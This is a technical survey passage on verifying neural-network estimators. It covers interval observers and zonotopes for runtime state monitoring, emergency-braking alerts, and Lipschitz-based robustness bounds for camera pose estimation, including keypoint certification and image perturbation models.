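The monitor stores the possible states as a box and computes each step's box from the previous one. The box contains combinations of values that the system cannot reach, and the next step treats them as possible starting points. The resulting growth of the box, called the wrapping effect, can continue without limit even when the true set of states is shrinking.

Suppose a state with two variables rotates by 45 degrees around the origin at each step and shrinks to 0.8 of its distance from it. The possible states initially fill a square with sides of length 1. After one step the square is tilted, and the smallest upright square around it has sides of 0.8 × √2 = 1.13. A monitor that stores only boxes then rotates this larger square:

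| Steps | Width from repeated boxes | True width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.64 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 11.8 | 0.012 |

The same loss occurs from one network layer to the next in interval arithmetic, but a monitor may run for millions of steps.

If M is the matrix that carries the estimation error from one step to the next, the widths of the box follow

new widths = |M| × old widths + a term for new noise and disturbances,

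where |M| is M without its minus signs. The widths stay bounded if |M| is stable, meaning that its repeated effect dies away. Stability of M alone is not enough, as the rotation shows.

A discrete-time interval observer keeps its bounds in order if M = A − LC has no negative entries. Then |M| = M, so the box stays bounded if the observer is stable, and this part of the calculation causes no wrapping. If the monitor also uses the state interval to bound the network's output, it adds a further width that grows with the previous widths. Lan's stability proof treats that added width as an outside disturbance, so it does not rule out the kind of growth seen in the example with the −0.6x command.

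A suitable gain may not exist. In the rotation example, M has the rows (0.57, −0.57) and (0.57, 0.57) when the gain is zero. If the only sensor measures the first variable, the gain can change only the first column, so the −0.57 in the second column remains. In *Interval Estimation for Bounded Jacobian Nonlinear Systems by Zonotope Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that a change of coordinates can relax the condition but makes the bounds looser.

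### Zonotopes

Xu and colleagues avoid the condition by replacing the box with a zonotope. A zonotope is a star set, as in the battery study, whose only constraints are that each α lies between −1 and 1. Its basis vectors are usually called generators, and a linear step transforms them exactly. The sum of the absolute values of a variable's entries in all the generators gives the half-width of its interval.

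The square in the rotation example has generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). After one step they are (0.283, 0.283) and (−0.283, 0.283), which give a width of 2 × 0.566 = 1.13. After two steps they are (0, 0.32) and (−0.32, 0), which give the true width of 0.64. The monitor still reports a box at every step, but it no longer computes the next step from that box.

Xu and colleagues' observer calculates a single estimate of the state and encloses the estimation error in a zonotope. For a linear system, this error set stays bounded if M is stable, whatever the signs of M's entries. They also allow a nonlinear term if its slopes have known lower and upper limits. They multiply the generators by the midpoints of these limits and enclose the remaining uncertainty in a small box. A neural network with smooth activations and known slope limits meets the method's assumptions, although the method is not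 specific to neural networks.

Every step adds generators for the noise and disturbances, so the list would grow without limit. A reduction step replaces some of them with a simpler set that encloses them. This keeps the computation manageable but reintroduces some wrapping. Xu and colleagues therefore also choose the gain to minimize a proven bound on the estimation error. This bound holds independently of the zonotope calculation.

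### Bounds during operation and proofs before deployment

A proof made before deployment has to cover every reading the system might receive, whereas a monitor needs an interval only for the current one. In the single-variable system, using sensor readings reduces the interval's long-run width from 1, with prediction alone, to 0.28. However, the monitor must finish its calculation within one time step, while a verifier can run for hours before the car is built. The monitor's guarantee also depends on engineers proving in advance that the gains meet the conditions.

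During operation, the monitor can check assumptions that an earlier proof had to make. If a reading falls outside its interval, at least one of those assumptions is false. Readings inside their intervals do not prove the assumptions true, as the undetected faults show. If the interval for a state extends beyond the safe range, the state may be unsafe or the interval may be too wide.

Lan used the bounds to trigger emergency braking. Whenever the lower bound on the next distance fell to 5 metres or less, the controlled car braked at 3 m/s². This happened at about 21, 66 and 69 seconds. The cars did not collide, whereas they crashed in the same simulation without the alert.

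An accurate alert can still come too late. If the car ahead keeps its speed, braking at 3 m/s² over 5 metres can remove a closing speed of at most √(2 × 3 × 5), or about 5.5 m/s. At a higher closing speed, the cars would collide even if the monitor's distance estimate were exact. Before the car is on the road, engineers have to prove that the alert leaves enough room to brake at every speed and distance at which it might occur.

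## Position and orientation from a camera: thousands of noisy inputs

The fuel gauge of 2022 has twelve noisy inputs. A network that reads a camera image has one for every pixel, or three in a colour image. Suppose such a network estimates an angle from 10,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, each off by at most 0.01. The error vector can have a 2-norm of up to 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. A Lipschitz constant of only 3 then gives an output interval of ±3 radians, or ±172 degrees, which includes almost every possible angle.

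Independent random errors drawn uniformly from within the same limits would typically move the output by only about one degree, but the guarantee has to cover the worst combination of errors.

### Measuring an error in orientation

An object's pose is its position and orientation. Avant and Morgansen (2022), in *On the sensitivity of pose estimation neural networks*, looked for provable limits on how far noise in an image can turn the estimated orientation. They measure this change by rotational distance, the angle of the single turn that carries one orientation into the other, which never exceeds 180 degrees (π radians). Subtracting the output numbers would be a poor measure, because headings of 359 and 1 degrees differ by 358 as numbers but are only two degrees apart as directions.

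A network can describe an orientation with numbers in several ways. For each one, Avant and Morgansen define a distance ratio constant μ, the greatest ratio of the rotational distance between two orientations to the ordinary distance between the numbers that describe them. If the network has Lipschitz constant K for its output numbers, noise of size r can rotate the estimated orientation by at most μKr.

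| Description of orientation | Numbers | μ |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential coordinates | 3 | 1 |
| Euler angles | 3 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Quaternion of length 1 | 4 | π/√2 ≈ 2.22 |
| Quaternion of any length | 4 | infinite |

Exponential coordinates are the direction of the axis of rotation multiplied by the angle in radians. Euler angles are three successive turns, such as yaw, pitch and roll. Avant and Morgansen do not derive a constant for Euler angles, but a short calculation gives one. At a pitch of 90 degrees, yaw and roll turn the object about the same line, so changing each by 0.1 radians can turn it by 0.2 radians, while the Euclidean length of the change in the angles is only 0.141. The constant is the ratio of the two, about 1.41. The ratio is smaller when the pitch is closer to zero, and is at most 1.09 for an aircraft that never pitches by more than 10 degrees.

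A quaternion describes a turn of angle θ with four numbers, which are cos(θ/2) and the three components of the axis direction multiplied by sin(θ/2). Their 2-norm must be 1, so designers usually divide a network's raw outputs by their 2-norm. This division can amplify noise without limit. For example, the outputs (0.001, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.001, 0, 0) are only 0.0014 apart, but after division they describe orientations 180 degrees apart. Avant and Morgansen built their network with exponential coordinates because any three numbers are valid, though Euler angles would also have worked.

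The choice between descriptions with a finite μ matters less than the table suggests. A small turn about a fixed axis moves a quaternion half as far as it moves exponential coordinates, so a network that outputs quaternions needs only half the slope. Halving 2.22 gives 1.11, a penalty of 11%.

### A soup can and a bound of 84 billion

Avant and Morgansen trained their network on 200,000 computer-generated pictures of a soup can in random poses, pasted onto photographs. Each picture had 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 inputs. On test pictures, the average errors were 13 degrees in orientation and 7 centimetres in position. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz bounds showed that the Lipschitz constant for the orientation was at most 84 billion.

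With that constant, the bound guarantees that the orientation changes by less than one radian only if the noise has a 2-norm of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in the usual 256 levels, two different pictures differ by at least 0.004 in 2-norm, so the guarantee covers no possible change to a digital picture. Avant and Morgansen say their bounds are very large but comparable to those for similar image classifiers.

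Much of this is presumably the looseness of multiplying layer bounds, but some of the steepness must be real. If the can turns once around a fixed axis in front of the camera, the picture ends as it began, so a network that outputs only the angle returns to its starting output, although the true angle has grown by 360 degrees. The gap between the output and the true angle has therefore shifted by 360 degrees. If the network is continuous, the gap must at some point have been an odd multiple of 180 degrees, where the estimate is exactly backwards. Extra outputs do not help, since the same is true of every continuous network that outputs exponential coordinates, Euler angles or quaternions.

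A network that is accurate for most views must make this reversal within a narrow range of them, so its slope there is steep. Restricting the range of orientations removes the problem. For example, the camera on an aircraft making its final approach never views the runway upside down.

### From keypoints to a pose

In many pose estimators, the network only locates known points on an object, called keypoints, and a geometric calculation works out the pose from them. Luo, Wei and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing certified such a system in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024). The system estimates the pose of a parked airliner from 23 keypoints. Its geometric step, Perspective-n-Point (PnP), searches for the pose in which the airliner's known three-dimensional points would appear closest to the detected ones.

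To certify the pose, Luo and colleagues work back from the permitted pose error to the permitted keypoint errors. For example, suppose two wingtips 60 metres apart are 300 metres from the camera and appear 200 pixels apart in the image. The estimated distance in metres is 60,000 divided by the measured separation in pixels, so near 200 pixels, each pixel of error changes the estimate by about 1.5 metres. If the distance may be off by 20 metres, the separation may be off by 13.3 pixels, or 6.7 pixels for each wingtip.

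This calculation is slightly unsafe because it approximates a curve with a straight line. A separation that is 13.3 pixels too small gives a distance of 321.4 metres, an error of 21.4 metres. The calculation is also stricter than necessary. If both wingtips appear 10 pixels too far to the right, they exceed their separate limits, but the distance is still correct and the sideways position is off by only 3 metres.

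The full problem has 46 keypoint coordinates and six limits on the pose: 10 degrees about each axis, 4 metres in two directions and 20 metres in the third. Luo and colleagues linearize PnP around the true pose to find which combinations of keypoint errors are permitted, then look for a large box inside that set, which gives each coordinate its own limit. In a test of 15 million random corners of such boxes, about one in 1,000 gave a pose error beyond the limits, and tightening the box by a factor of 1.5 reduced this to seven in a million. So even when the keypoint limits hold, the pose limits hold only with high probability.

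The pose limits are far looser than in the example with two wingtips. When Luo and colleagues drew random pose errors within these limits, only about three in 100,000 kept every keypoint inside its own limits. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that the system is unsafe.

The verifier must show that the keypoints stay within their limits. For each keypoint, the network produces a heatmap, a grid of numbers whose highest entry marks the keypoint's position. Luo and colleagues average the heatmap over blocks as large as the permitted error, and the verifier must prove that the block around the true keypoint always has the highest average. The proof applies to the original network only if each heatmap has a single, symmetrical peak. They checked the symmetry statistically on 7,000 images but did not prove it.

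### Verifying all keypoints together

Luo and Liu (2026), two members of the group, removed the separate limits in *From Decoupled to Coupled*. Their method first computes a zonotope containing every heatmap the network can produce. A mixed-integer program then searches the zonotope for heatmaps whose highest entries give a combination of keypoint errors outside the permitted joint set. If there are none, the method certifies the keypoints. With 23 heatmaps of 64 × 64 entries, the program starts with about 94,000 binary variables. Discarding entries that can never be the highest reduces that number to about 50 on average in the easier cases.

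They compared the two methods on a network with 39 layers and 657,000 parameters. In this test, the brightness of the whole image could change by up to 2 steps out of 255:

| Permitted pose error | Passed random tests | Proved jointly | Proved separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°, 4 m, 20 m | 100% | 99% | 54.5% |
| 5°, 2 m, 10 m | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 2°, 0.8 m, 4 m | 100% | 63.7% | 0% |
| 1°, 0.4 m, 2 m | 88.6% | 7.2% | 0% |

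Both methods took about a minute per image. The random tests tried 100 images from each permitted set, so they give an upper limit on the share of images that any sound method could verify. The percentages count only images on which the network was already accurate enough. At the strictest limits, 97 of the 200 images qualified, so the network needs to improve on the other 103 before a better verifier could help with them.

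Larger networks can be verified if the requirements are loose. Luo and colleagues used the separate method on a network with 12 million parameters and inputs of 256 × 256 pixels, with pose limits of 15 degrees, 6 metres and 30 metres. They changed the images with 3 × 3 squares of random pixels and proved about 94% of cases, taking five minutes on average when the squares missed the airliner and 26 minutes when they covered keypoints.

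Luo and Liu prove that their method is sound for keypoints. But their permitted set comes from the linearized PnP, so the guarantee for the pose is approximate.

### Images that a camera could produce

Luo and colleagues take a photograph and a few altered versions of it, and allow the input to be any weighted average of these images. The proofs would be much harder if every pixel could vary independently. For brightness, the altered versions are one darker and one brighter image, so a single unknown describes every allowed image, even though the network has 12,288 inputs.

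An example with two inputs shows how this can narrow the range of possible outputs. Suppose a network takes two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.3 and returns their difference, 0.2, as a simple edge detector would. If the brightness of both pixels changes by the same amount, the output stays at 0.2. If each pixel can change independently by up to 0.1, the output can be anything from 0 to 0.4, where 0 means that the network detects no edge.

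A Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm gives the same bound whether the inputs change together or independently. If each of the 12,288 inputs changes by 2/255, the image moves a distance of 0.87 in either case.

Weighted averages represent changes in brightness and contrast better than changes in objects. For another test, Luo and colleagues pasted people and vehicles into the photographs. Averaging an image with a truck on the left and one with a truck on the right gives two half-transparent trucks, not one truck in the middle. A proof for all such averages covers many images that no camera would take and leaves out most places where the truck could be. Verification was still harder when the objects overlapped the airliner. At the loosest pose limits, Luo and Liu proved 95% of cases with one altered image but 52% with four, and the average time rose from 40 to 231 seconds.

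Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their sets do not cover camera movement. The 2025 verification contest, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, includes a problem set that does, but it converts the movement into pixel noise. The camera moves slightly along one line or turns about one axis, and the designers record the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes. These ranges turn a single unknown into a box with 5,376 dimensions, one for each colour value in a 32 × 56 image. The box contains every image from the movement, but also images in which half the scene has moved left and the other half right.

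*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) models camera movement with homographies, the transformations that relate two views of a flat surface, such as a runway. The paper gives a formula for each pixel's value in terms of the camera's pose and derives linear bounds on that value as the camera moves. The method showed that realistic camera movement could make a runway classifier fail.

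### A pose estimator with a geometric image model

An image model can also provide the training data and the test points, as the simulated tank did for Zakrzewski's fuel gauge. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, describe a flat target, such as runway markings or a road sign, as a set of polygons. Their model uses the camera's focal length and pose to calculate where the corners appear, then makes every pixel inside a polygon white and every other pixel black. They train a network to recover the pose from these images, then test it on a grid of poses.

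In the notation used for the fuel gauge, with K_ψ for the image model and K_f for the network, their limit on the pose error is

(δ + η)(K_f K_ψ + 1) + K_f √n + ε.

Here η is the greatest distance from any pose to a grid pose, ε is the largest error on the grid, δ is the greatest distance between two poses that give the same image, and n is the maximum number of pixels that can have the wrong colour. A hundred wrong pixels contribute 10K_f, whether they are scattered or in one clump. Santa Cruz and colleagues exclude large objects in front of the target and changes in overall lighting, which would affect more than n pixels. They use separate filters to remove the background.

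The formula has a serious gap, because K_ψ cannot be finite. When the edge of a polygon crosses the centre of a pixel, the pixel switches from black to white, and the image changes by a distance of 1 however little the camera has moved. One can repair the bound by counting pixels instead. If at most n′ pixels switch between any pose and the nearest grid pose, the triangle inequality limits the error to

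K_f √(n + n′) + η + ε,

without needing δ. A tiny movement can switch a whole column of pixels along a straight edge, so a finer grid does not reduce n′ to zero. Alternatively, the model could give each pixel a shade of grey according to how much of it the target covers. That shade changes gradually, and K_ψ is then finite.

The grid also takes a long time to compute. Dividing the range of each of the six pose variables into 20 intervals gives 86 million poses. At the speeds Santa Cruz and colleagues report for 640 × 480-pixel images, generating an image for each pose, one at a time, would take three and a half days for the road sign and a month for the runway markings.

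In real images of the road sign at full resolution, corners were up to about 3 pixels from where the image model placed them. If a sign's outline is 400 pixels long and all of it is off by 3 pixels, about 1,200 pixels have the wrong colour. These contribute 35K_f to the limit, compared with 10K_f for a hundred faulty pixels, so errors in the image model can easily outweigh sensor noise.

### Pixel limits against limits on causes

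| Description of the errors | Unknowns | Covers | Omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limit on every pixel | thousands | sensor noise and rounding, in any combination | anything that changes a pixel by more than its limit |
| Brightness or contrast | 1 | uniform changes within the range | shadows, glare, sensor noise |
| Averages of a few images | 1 to 4 | the given images and blends of them | the same objects in other places |
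| Camera pose, through a geometric model | up to 6 | every viewpoint in the range | dirt, unmodelled objects, lens errors |

Limits on causes seem to give tighter intervals, at the price of trusting an image model. The claim about tightness is correct if the pixel limits come from the same causes, as in the contest's camera movements. The box then contains every image the causes can produce, so the network's exact output range over the box can only be wider. (A verifier's interval might still be narrower for the box, if its approximation of the image model is loose enough.)

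Moving the camera by the width of one pixel can turn a white pixel at the edge of a runway marking black, a change of 1. A proof for an arbitrarily chosen pixel limit, such as 0.01, does not cover that movement, although it covers countless patterns that no camera would record. Pixel limits therefore also depend on the assumption that nothing in the scene changes.

The two descriptions can also be combined. In the edge-detector example, suppose a lamp brightens one pixel by 0.10 and the other by 0.08. The output is then 0.22, and a proof that assumes equal brightening is wrong. Allowing each pixel a further error of 0.01 beyond the common change gives an interval from 0.18 to 0.22, which contains the true output and is still a tenth as wide as the interval for independent errors of 0.1. Zakrzewski handles an inaccurate tank model the same way, but this works less well for a camera because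 small errors add up over so many inputs. An extra error of 0.001 in each of 12,288 inputs can have a 2-norm of up to 0.11.

A proof of this kind cannot show during a flight that an image lies outside the set the proof covers. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents data for vision-based landing, describes a system that estimates its own uncertainty and monitors itself with a method from satellite navigation, where receivers check for measurements that are inconsistent with the rest. Keypoints suit this check because 23 of them supply 46 numbers for six unknowns, so a single misplaced keypoint will usually not fit the pose implied by the others. The monitor cannot detect an error that shifts all the keypoints to match a different pose, however, because they remain consistent with one another.
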